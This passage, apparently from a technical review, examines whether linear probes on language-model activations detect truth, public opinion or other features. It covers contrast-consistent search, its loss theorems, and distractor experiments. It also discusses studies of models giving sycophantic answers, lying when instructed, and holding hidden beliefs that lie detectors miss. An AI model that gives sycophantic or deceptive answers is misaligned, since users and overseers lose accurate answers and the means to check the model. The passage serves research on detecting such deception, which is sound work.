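Changing the question can cause the same problem as negating the statement. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, and fitted a probe to benchmark labels using the activation just before the reply. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", so that "Yes" meant the answer was wrong.

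Jang and colleagues then compared activations for the same input under different instructions. The activations differed mostly along a few directions, typically about eight. Removing these directions from the probe raised its AUROC to 0.802 on the negated question, and from 0.504 to 0.827 on a task about whether one statement follows from another. The corrected probe therefore does not depend much on which word the model has to say. The researchers needed no labels to find the directions, but they fitted the probe itself to benchmark labels, so any mistakes people made in those labels still affect it.

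All these tests favour truth over association, likelihood and the form of the answer, but a probe that reads what most people think would pass them too. People who think that Paris is in France also reject "Paris is not in France", accept the German translation of "Paris is in France", and have opinions on cities, animals and numbers.

### Misconceptions and contested claims

To separate public opinion from truth, a researcher could train a probe on ordinary facts and test it on misconceptions that the model does not share. Few such results have been published. TruthfulQA, the set of misconception questions that Joshi and colleagues used, is an obvious source of test items. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions appear often in training data, so public opinion and likelihood favour the same wrong answers. If the probe still picked the right ones, that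 would be evidence against it tracking either opinion or likelihood. The probe would have to be trained on other data, because one trained on TruthfulQA could learn to prefer whichever answer is less popular.

Azaria and Mitchell's closest example is "The Earth is flat". Their probe gave it a score of 0.03, although OPT-6.7b assigned it a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates". The sentences differ in length, which affects their probabilities, but the result is still evidence that the probe does not track likelihood. The probe could still be tracking public opinion, because most people also know that the Earth is not flat.

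Claims that people used to believe provide better evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era accepted from falsehoods that they did not. Its direction was almost at right angles to their truth probe's direction. This suggests that the model represents past beliefs separately from whatever the truth probe reads. The truth probe could still be reading present-day opinion, which agrees with its training labels.

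Contested claims, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example "France is hexagonal", are harder to use because they have no agreed answer. Supervised datasets leave them out, so they miss cases where the model's view and the majority's might differ.

Moral statements with broad agreement are a partial exception, because researchers can label them by what people generally accept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. The fictional ones include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", labelled true. The ethical ones describe behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, and are labelled by whether people generally recognise it as ethical. A probe trained on any one kind of statement transferred well to the others.

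Ying and colleagues treat this transfer as evidence of a truth direction that covers many subjects, and they may be right. But Frodo is fictional, and the ethical labels record public opinion by design. A direction that tracks whether people who know the subject would accept a statement would transfer in the same way, and it would describe the labels for these two kinds of statement more accurately than "true" does.

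### When the user is wrong

Researchers can also test whose belief a probe finds by having a user state an opinion that conflicts with both the facts and the majority view. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same question and biography but a different preferred answer, in which the model kept its original choice.

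Probes trained on factual statements did little better than chance here, with an AUROC of about 0.55. If the probes tracked the model's original answer, and the model still believed that answer while agreeing with the user, the probes should have classified the switched answers as false. They did not, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

The model may have changed its belief. A user with a doctorate in mathematics is usually right about mathematics, and a model that gives weight to this is not necessarily lying. Shapira and colleagues' finding that models also revise their answers in response to claims from other sources suggests the same explanation. Alternatively, the model may keep its original belief but represent it along a direction that the factual probes miss. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one, including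 the sycophantic answers, so the activations do distinguish switched answers from unswitched ones. That distinction may not be between belief and pretence, though, since a model that had been persuaded might also have different activations.

Training a model as a chat assistant seems to contribute to the problem. Ying and colleagues fitted probes to factual statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. Before chat training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B versions of Llama. After it, the AUROC was 0.62 in the 70B version and 0.59 in the 8B version. Models also may not use the direction that works on every dataset. Adding it to the activations made the models' answers slightly worse, while adding directions specific to one kind of statement increased their confidence in correct answers.

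*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports more overlap between sycophancy and falsehood. It uses the same template for both tasks so that differences in format don't affect the comparison, and builds its truth direction by Marks and Tegmark's method. Across twelve models, the attention heads that contributed most to the truth direction and those that contributed most to the sycophancy direction had 40 to 87 per cent in common. On the most important shared heads, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.43 and 0.81, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The truth direction therefore captures only part of what happens when a model gives in to a user.

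Other researchers train probes for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains them on individual layers and heads. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses the activations at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning to predict how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the user's wrong one. This prediction combines the two views in one number. A probe for the user's belief would have to identify what the user thinks whether or not the model agrees, as Zhu and colleagues' probes did for characters in stories.

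High accuracy on a sycophancy dataset can also be misleading. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separated sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in two models. Questions of fact and questions of opinion differ in subject and wording, so a probe could separate them without detecting sycophancy. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, steering directions for one kind of sycophancy worked almost as well on the other, which suggests a shared mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they lost at least half their effect when transferred.

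Ying and colleagues also tested whether probes follow the facts or the user's expectations. They placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that tracks the facts should then have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracks the user's expectations should have an AUROC near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored close to chance, at about 0.55, so neither the facts nor the user's expectations alone explain the scores. The probes may be reading a mixture of the two, or the instruction may weaken the feature they read.

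The labels in this experiment depend on the user's request, and those in the sycophancy experiment depend on the model's own earlier answer. Neither set is just a record of what people believe to be true, so these tests can reveal failures that tests on ordinary facts cannot. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found a similar failure. Detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to hold a hidden belief, which he had verified, than on models only told to lie.

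## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth without labels?

A supervised probe can learn only from questions that people can answer, and it may also learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right when a yes-or-no question has a clear answer, whatever people believe. It looks for a direction in the activations along which the two answers get opposite scores.

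Burns also hoped that label-free methods would make experiments on current models more informative about future ones. CCS runs the same way whether or not people know the answers, so success on questions people can check is some evidence that it would work on questions they can't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because language models learn from text people wrote, and future models may know things that no such text contains.

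### From a question to a score

CCS starts with a set of unanswered questions. For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes", called x+, and one that answers "No", called x−. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review. The researcher then runs both texts through the model and stores the activation at the last token of each.

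The two activations in a pair differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. A probe that detected the word "Yes" would also give the two halves of every pair opposite scores, so CCS has to remove the effect of the word first. It normalises each half separately, subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts.

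In an invented example, one number in the activation is 5 for texts that end in "Yes" and −5 for texts that end in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. A question whose correct answer is yes then gives 6 for its "Yes" text and −6 for its "No" text, and a question whose correct answer is no gives 4 and −4. If the set contains equal numbers of each kind of question, the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so only the effect of truth remains.

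If nine in ten of the correct answers are yes, the averages become 5.8 and −5.8. After subtraction, the yes questions have values of 0.2 and −0.2, and the no questions −1.8 and 1.8. If every correct answer is yes, the subtraction removes the difference between true and false answers along with the difference between "yes" and "no". Burns and colleagues used only balanced training sets, as Angsten and Hays (2023) point out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. A researcher who does not know the answers cannot be sure of balancing them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods on training sets of computer commands that were 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe, and on mathematics solutions with varying shares of correct ones. No method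 worked reliably when the data were imbalanced.

After normalisation, CCS trains a linear probe of the usual kind, p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b). In place of a loss based on labels, it uses the sum of two losses for each pair:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is small when at least one of the two scores is close to 0. The table shows both losses for several pairs of scores.

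| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe trained on the consistency loss alone could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 for every input, and one trained on the confidence loss alone could do so by always outputting 0. Summing the two losses penalises both solutions, although a probe that ignores its input can still get the total down to 0.20 by always outputting 0.4.

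An optimiser adjusts w and b to reduce the average total across all the pairs. Burns and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. Choosing the probe this way also requires no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). For the first pair in the table, this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.

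### Which end is "true"?

The 0.85 means "yes" only if high scores mean "true", and the loss does not determine whether they do. Reversing the signs of w and b turns every score p into 1 − p. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes a pair with 0.1 and 0.9, and its total loss is 0.01 either way. When the two scores do not add up to 1, the reversal changes the confidence loss a little, but the change depends on whether they add up to more or less than 1, not on which answer is correct. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true.

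Burns and colleagues tried both assignments of true and false to the probe's two groups on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This takes one piece of information from the labels and means that CCS can never score below 50 per cent. They also described a way to avoid using labels. Suppose a probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Spain" in different groups. If the groups separate true from false, exactly one of these statements is true, so "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" must be false, and the group it lands in is the false one. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used similar logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully label-free. But researchers have mostly kept the simpler approach, and Canavan and colleagues still pick whichever sign gives the higher AUROC.

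Neither approach determines whose belief the probe has found. Someone who thinks that humans have exactly five senses will reject the statement that they do not. A probe that tracks public opinion might give the "Yes" text 0.97 and the "No" text 0.03, while a probe that tracks the facts gives 0.03 and 0.97. Both probes have a loss of 0.0009. Because CCS uses no labels, wrong labels can't push the probe towards public opinion, but nothing in the loss favours the truth. Farquhar and colleagues later proved the much more general result that features unrelated to knowledge can also satisfy the loss.

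### What Burns and colleagues found in 2022

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models that are small by current standards. Its ten datasets covered the tone of reviews, the topics of news articles, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense, with up to 1,000 examples from each. Each dataset had about nine prompt wordings. CCS was trained on 60 per cent of the examples and tested on the rest.

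Burns and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers also shifted the cut-off until the model gave each answer half of the time. This calibration raised the average accuracy of direct asking from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. They used logistic regression on labelled activations as an upper reference point. The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

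| Accuracy (per cent) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS was 4 points more accurate on average than asking directly, which closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and the labelled probe. Much of that gain came from T5, which improved by 12.7 points. The other four models improved by a little under 2 points on average. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much when the prompt was reworded.

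A probe trained on one dataset often worked on the others. Training on Amazon product reviews, for example, gave an average accuracy of 71.8 per cent across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. This transfer is good evidence that CCS was not exploiting a quirk of each dataset, but it does not show whether the probes found truth or what people would say, because people wrote or checked the correct answers.

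Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models give wrong answers. They put absurd questions and answers at the start of the prompt, including claims that telescopes work by eye beams and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. If a model copies the pattern, its answers should get worse while its knowledge stays the same. Answers got clearly worse in only one model, UnifiedQA, whose calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

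This result doesn't clearly show that the probe reads what the model knows when its answers are wrong. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, so the strange text may have confused UnifiedQA without making it imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. UnifiedQA's encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the answer. The CCS figures above come from the encoder. In the decoder, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers.

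An experiment with DeBERTa gives better evidence that CCS does more than copy the model's output. Burns and colleagues placed the candidate answer in the middle of the prompt, so the model's predictions at the final token should contain little information about it. CCS was 93.7 per cent accurate on Amazon reviews, while the model's predictions were 71.6 per cent accurate.

### What the results did not show

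CCS can work only if the activations contain a direction that separates true from false inputs. Burns and colleagues wrote that this requires a model that can evaluate a statement and actually does so while processing it, but they did not know when models meet these conditions. They had not tested CCS on models that lie deliberately because they lacked a suitable experiment.

Burns was more explicit when he described the work to AI safety researchers. He did not think the results showed that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that future models will represent truth in a simple way when people do not know the answer. He also did not think the paper had shown that researchers could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, in current or future models. He thought CCS might be part of a larger method that could make this distinction, because it at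 least has no built-in preference for human opinion.

### How much of the work does the loss do?

Burns and colleagues' results suggest that the consistency requirement contributes little to finding truth, because two simpler methods do almost as well as CCS. Both use the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair. One finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component, and reached an average accuracy of 70.1 per cent. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, and reached 70.2 per cent. CCS reached 71.2 per cent, so its loss function added about one percentage point.

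The similarity is less surprising after some algebra. Let X be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and Y the score of the matching "No" text. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. A method that only looks for high variance therefore rewards roughly the same things as the CCS loss. What both methods need is the contrast pairs, which hold nearly everything constant except which answer is true.

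Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, came to the same conclusion from the way CCS makes predictions. The averaged answer exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x+) > p(x−). Because the constant b cancels out, this happens exactly when w·(x+ − x−) > 0, where x+ and x− now stand for the normalised activations. So CCS classifies a question only by the difference between the two halves' activations, and its answer can be right even when its scores make little sense as probabilities. If both halves score above 0.5, the scores imply that "Yes" and "No" are both probably true, but the probe still answers correctly if the right one scores higher.

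For this reason, Fry and colleagues advise against reading the scores as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, CCS appeared much more confident with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder than with those from its decoder, but its accuracy was 52.3 per cent on the encoder and 97.8 per cent on the decoder.

Fry and colleagues then designed a simpler loss that rewards directions along which the two halves of a pair are far apart and their midpoint is close to zero, with a setting, λ, that balances the two aims. With λ chosen to imitate CCS, the new probes pointed in a similar direction to CCS probes. Their average cosine similarity was 0.63, while the similarity between separate runs of CCS was itself only 0.78. With λ chosen for accuracy, the new loss averaged 75.6 per cent across four sets of activations and five datasets, against 71.1 per cent for CCS and 73.1 per cent for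 the top principal component. They used labels to choose λ, so the 75.6 per cent is not a fully label-free result, whereas the principal component needs no such setting.

### Many probes with nearly the same accuracy

Because the sign is chosen after the fact, 50 per cent is also the wrong baseline. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested untrained probes with random weights, picking the better sign as Burns and colleagues had done. On some easy datasets these probes averaged 75 per cent accuracy. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random probes averaged 63.9 per cent, about 7 points below CCS. Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline, but pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy cuts the error rate to a fifth.

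Roger also tested whether CCS finds one special direction. He trained 20 CCS probes in turn, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, going from 92 per cent for the first probe to 91 per cent for the second on UnifiedQA with all the datasets combined. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that CCS finds only one of them. Combinations of the probes also tended to work. Since each of the 20 probes can be in or out of a combination, there are about a million candidates, whereas Burns had hoped that only a few would need telling apart.

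Burns replied that many directions need not mean many beliefs. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them, and all may give the same answers. Roger's own results offer some support for this. When he removed the single direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 per cent. To see how this can happen, suppose every true statement sits at (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1). Each coordinate classifies perfectly and the two coordinates are at right angles, yet the groups differ in only one underlying way.

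The 20 probes are therefore poor evidence that a model holds separate representations of its own belief, public opinion and so on. But they do not rule it out, because Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, and on those datasets such representations would mostly give the same answers.

Roger also found that the loss was often poor on new questions, sometimes higher than the 0.20 that a probe gets by always answering 0.4. In many test pairs, the probes rated both halves true or both halves false, so they lacked the logical consistency that was supposed to pick out truth. Accuracy stayed high because the correct half usually still scored higher, as in Fry and colleagues' analysis. Burns considered accuracy more important than loss, and noted that a label-free method can include the difficult questions in its training set.

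CCS was less dependable on GPT-J, the only one of the original six models designed like those behind today's chatbots. Adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer, although supervised probes still worked there. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger suspects that the last layer mostly keeps information that helps predict the next token, which after such a remark may no longer include whether the earlier answer was true.

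### Later work on the two losses

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reran the method on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points per dataset. Probes that read the answer token were 99 per cent accurate on statements about cities and 93 per cent on Amazon reviews. On two harder reasoning datasets they averaged 59 and 54 per cent, close to chance. On some other datasets, the result depended heavily on the starting point.

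Schouten and Bloem then trained probes with one loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, and from 60 to 70 per cent with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss was originally meant to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, so they blocked that solution in other ways, such as by fixing the length of w. The consistency loss alone still did badly, averaging between 58 and 77 per cent.

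Their explanation is that a probe can easily be consistent along a direction where the activations barely vary. If every text scores between 0.49 and 0.51, the scores of any pair add up to about 1, whatever the texts say. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with high variance, and in contrast pairs the direction with the highest variance is often truth. Schouten and Bloem instead measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary, which gives an exact solution that does not depend on a random start. Their method performs about as well as CCS.

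Other label-free methods have since overtaken CCS on some benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It reached 77 per cent accuracy on mathematics problems, against 67 per cent for CCS, and 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, against 63 per cent. The CCS figures are the best over all layers and both signs, so they overstate its accuracy. Because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, 63 per cent is a weak result for a method meant to find what a model knows regardless of what people believe.

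Schouten and Bloem's results also suggest when CCS should fail. The confidence loss draws the probe towards high-variance directions, whether or not they relate to truth. If the halves of the pairs differ more strongly in some other respect than in truth, CCS is likely to find that difference instead.

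## Why can a label-free method find a prominent feature instead of knowledge?

The CCS loss depends only on how a probe scores the two halves of each contrast pair, so a probe can satisfy it by sorting the questions by something other than their answers. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can satisfy the loss perfectly by sorting on any yes-or-no property of the questions. In their experiments, label-free methods picked out an inserted word or a character's opinion instead of the answer.

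### Two theorems about the loss

The first theorem starts from any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. Imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score p(x+) = h and the "No" text the score p(x−) = 1 − h. According to the theorem, this probe has a loss of zero, which is the lowest possible, and its answer to every question is h. The proof just puts the scores into the formulas:

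consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0

answer = [h + (1 − (1 − h))] / 2 = h

Here is the animal rule applied to four questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal? | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
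| Are spiders insects? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is iron a metal? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, and its loss is zero on all four. A probe that answers all four correctly also has a loss of zero. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each, including the way most people would answer, has a probe with zero loss.

A real probe ends in a sigmoid, so its scores never quite reach 0 or 1. The second theorem covers this case. Take any probe p, let f be the answers it gives, and let g be any other pattern of yes and no answers to the same questions. The new probe

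p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

has the same loss as p and gives the answers g. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two things is true. So f ⊕ g is 0 on questions where the two patterns agree, and there the scores stay as they were. Where they disagree, f ⊕ g is 1 and each score s becomes 1 − s.

Suppose p gives the two cat texts scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so it answers yes, but g requires a no. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it only rewards scores near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and replaced the formula with the squared minimum of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.01 both times. So for any trained probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, some probe gives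 those answers with exactly the same loss as the trained one.

### Can a linear probe express the property?

The theorems show that these probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. Which probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and they know of no argument that any of these leads to knowledge. Still, the CCS loss does not determine the answer to any question, even those it trains on, whereas the labels in supervised training determine the right answers to at least the training questions.

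It can be hard to tell whether a linear probe can express a given property. Fry and colleagues showed that CCS classifies a question by the difference between its two activations, one for each half of a pair. If both halves end in the word "Banana", whatever the word adds to both activations cancels out, so a plain "Banana" feature is useless to the probe. The probe needs a feature that combines the word with the answer, as in this example based on film reviews.

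| Text ends in | Answer | Inserted word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, which is their exclusive or written with +1 and −1. It has opposite values in the two halves of every pair, so it passes the consistency test. Normalisation does not remove it, because it averages zero over the texts ending in "positive" and zero over those ending in "negative". Truth has the same structure, because a text is true when its last word matches the tone of the review and false otherwise.

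No weighted sum of the answer column and the word column can produce the combination column, so a linear probe can use the combination only if the model has already computed it. It is not clear why a model would. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Sam Marks in which models did represent the exclusive or of two features as its own direction, and argues that this is how a distractor leaks into the difference between the two halves.

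If the model represents both truth and the combination, a label-free method will tend to find the more salient one, meaning the one along which the activations vary more. In an invented example, truth shifts an activation by 1 unit in either direction, and the combination shifts it by 2 units along a different line. The halves of each pair then differ by 2 units along the truth line and 4 along the combination line. The variances of these differences are 4 and 16, so the top principal component is the combination. With weights of length 1, a CCS probe along the truth line scores the halves 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.07. Along the combination line, it scores them 0.88 and 0.12, for a loss of 0.01. Longer weights bring both losses close to zero, so a CCS probe could settle on either feature, depending on its initial weights.

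### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three models from 2022 or earlier: Google's T5-11B (11 billion parameters), T5-FLAN-XXL, which is T5-11B trained further to follow instructions, and DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B (70 billion parameters). Their data were positive and negative film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and short texts to classify by topic (DBpedia). They compared CCS with the top principal component (PCA) and with k-means, a clustering method. They trained every probe from 50 random starting points and reported all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

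The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla and film reviews, all three methods classified the tone of the reviews well before the words were added, but accuracy on tone fell to 50 per cent afterwards. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and a substantial number of runs separated the two words perfectly. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss would have hidden this split without ensuring that the chosen probe was the right one.

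The other results varied with the strength of the competing features. On the topic task, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct choice than with the inserted word, and PCA and k-means still found the correct choice. The inserted word had less effect on the probes for T5-FLAN-XXL, though some CCS probes still learned it. In T5-11B, every label-free method performed at chance on the topic task even without an inserted word. Logistic regression with labels solved the task, so the activations contained the information, but it was apparently not salient enough for a label-free method to find.

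The experiment shows that the loss does not prevent a probe from learning irrelevant features, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice, since nobody would add "Banana" to a real dataset. A competing opinion is a more realistic distractor.

### Alice's stated opinion

In the second experiment, the prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. A sentence after the review gives Alice's view, which is positive or negative at random. The prompt then asks "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

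On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the tone of the review poorly. This time CCS's results did not split into two groups. The pattern was similar on the other datasets and models. One mention of Alice's view was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but for T5-FLAN-XXL the researchers had to repeat it five times, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." They suspect that instruction training made the model more robust.

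Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probes had found Alice's belief, because their results fit equally well with a probe that detects whether the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice or one of each. This is the combination from the table above, with Alice's word in place of "Banana", and detecting it requires no understanding of who Alice is.

Another possibility is that the probe detects what the speaker would say next. In the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so "I think it is positive" is a natural ending when Alice thinks so too. One could test the first explanation by reporting Alice's opinion without either answer word, for instance by writing that she told her friends to see the film. A probe that only matches words should then fail.

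Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations still encoded the review's tone. The label-free methods failed because of how they chose among the available features.

### Alice's implied opinion

The third experiment removes the word-matching problem. The prompt gives Chinchilla three worked examples in which Alice picks the topic of a text from two choices, then a fourth text for her to classify. In the modified version, Alice answers wrongly whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt describes her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". The examples are the same for every question, so the wording doesn't reveal Alice's answer to the fourth.

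Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer, and the rest gave the correct topic. The probes did well on all the other texts, so the errors were specific to companies. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, but a plot of the activations showed four groups, divided by the correct choice and by Alice's choice. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods could also have gone wrong.

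What counts as the truth here is debatable. The last line of the prompt has the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice always gets companies wrong, then for a text about a company, that line is true exactly when the choice is incorrect. A probe that follows Alice might be rating whether the line is true, and a probe that gives the right topic might be ignoring what the line claims. The experiment still shows that CCS can find either kind of probe.

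The result has not held up well on smaller models. On T5-11B, most CCS probes seemed to learn only whether a text was about a company. T5-FLAN-XXL gave the correct topic with or without Alice's bias. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three newer models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and could not reproduce the result. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in every condition and none followed Alice on companies.

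Alice's bias did change the models' written answers. When Laurito and colleagues asked for the topic directly, it cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on companies from 96 to 39 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's from 97 to 17 per cent. The label-free probes still found the correct topic when the written answers followed Alice's bias, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped for. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference from Chinchilla is size, since a 7-billion-parameter model may not represent Alice's bias clearly enough for a probe to find. If so, the results from the smaller models are less reassuring about label-free probes than they seem.

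### The same question in three prompts

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment with no distractor. They took questions from TruthfulQA, added a correct or incorrect answer to each, and asked whether it was right. The "literal" version of the prompt adds instructions to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" version attributes the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

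On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly with the plain prompt. The other two prompts gave better results, especially for PCA and k-means. T5-11B was mostly at chance whatever the prompt, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no consistent pattern. The researchers argue that a method that detects knowledge should not be affected by such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose the right prompt when nobody knows the answers.

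One could object that the instructions change what the model computes. A model prompted with "without falling prey to any common myths" may evaluate the answer more carefully, and the probe's improvement would then reflect that evaluation. Later results from Laurito and colleagues are relevant to this objection. They used CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements with many deliberate traps, because they found too many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA. The table shows average accuracy on Mistral-7B.

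| Method | Plain prompt | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The instructions seem to have made truth more prominent, and the label-free methods benefited. The instructions did not make the correct answers easier to read from the activations, because a probe trained with labels did equally well with every prompt. Including the professor in the prompt made little difference, since PCA did as well with the instructions alone.

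### What agreement between methods shows

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often in every case than they would if their errors were independent, even though only CCS was designed around consistency. For example, two independent classifiers that are each 80 per cent accurate would agree on 68 per cent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

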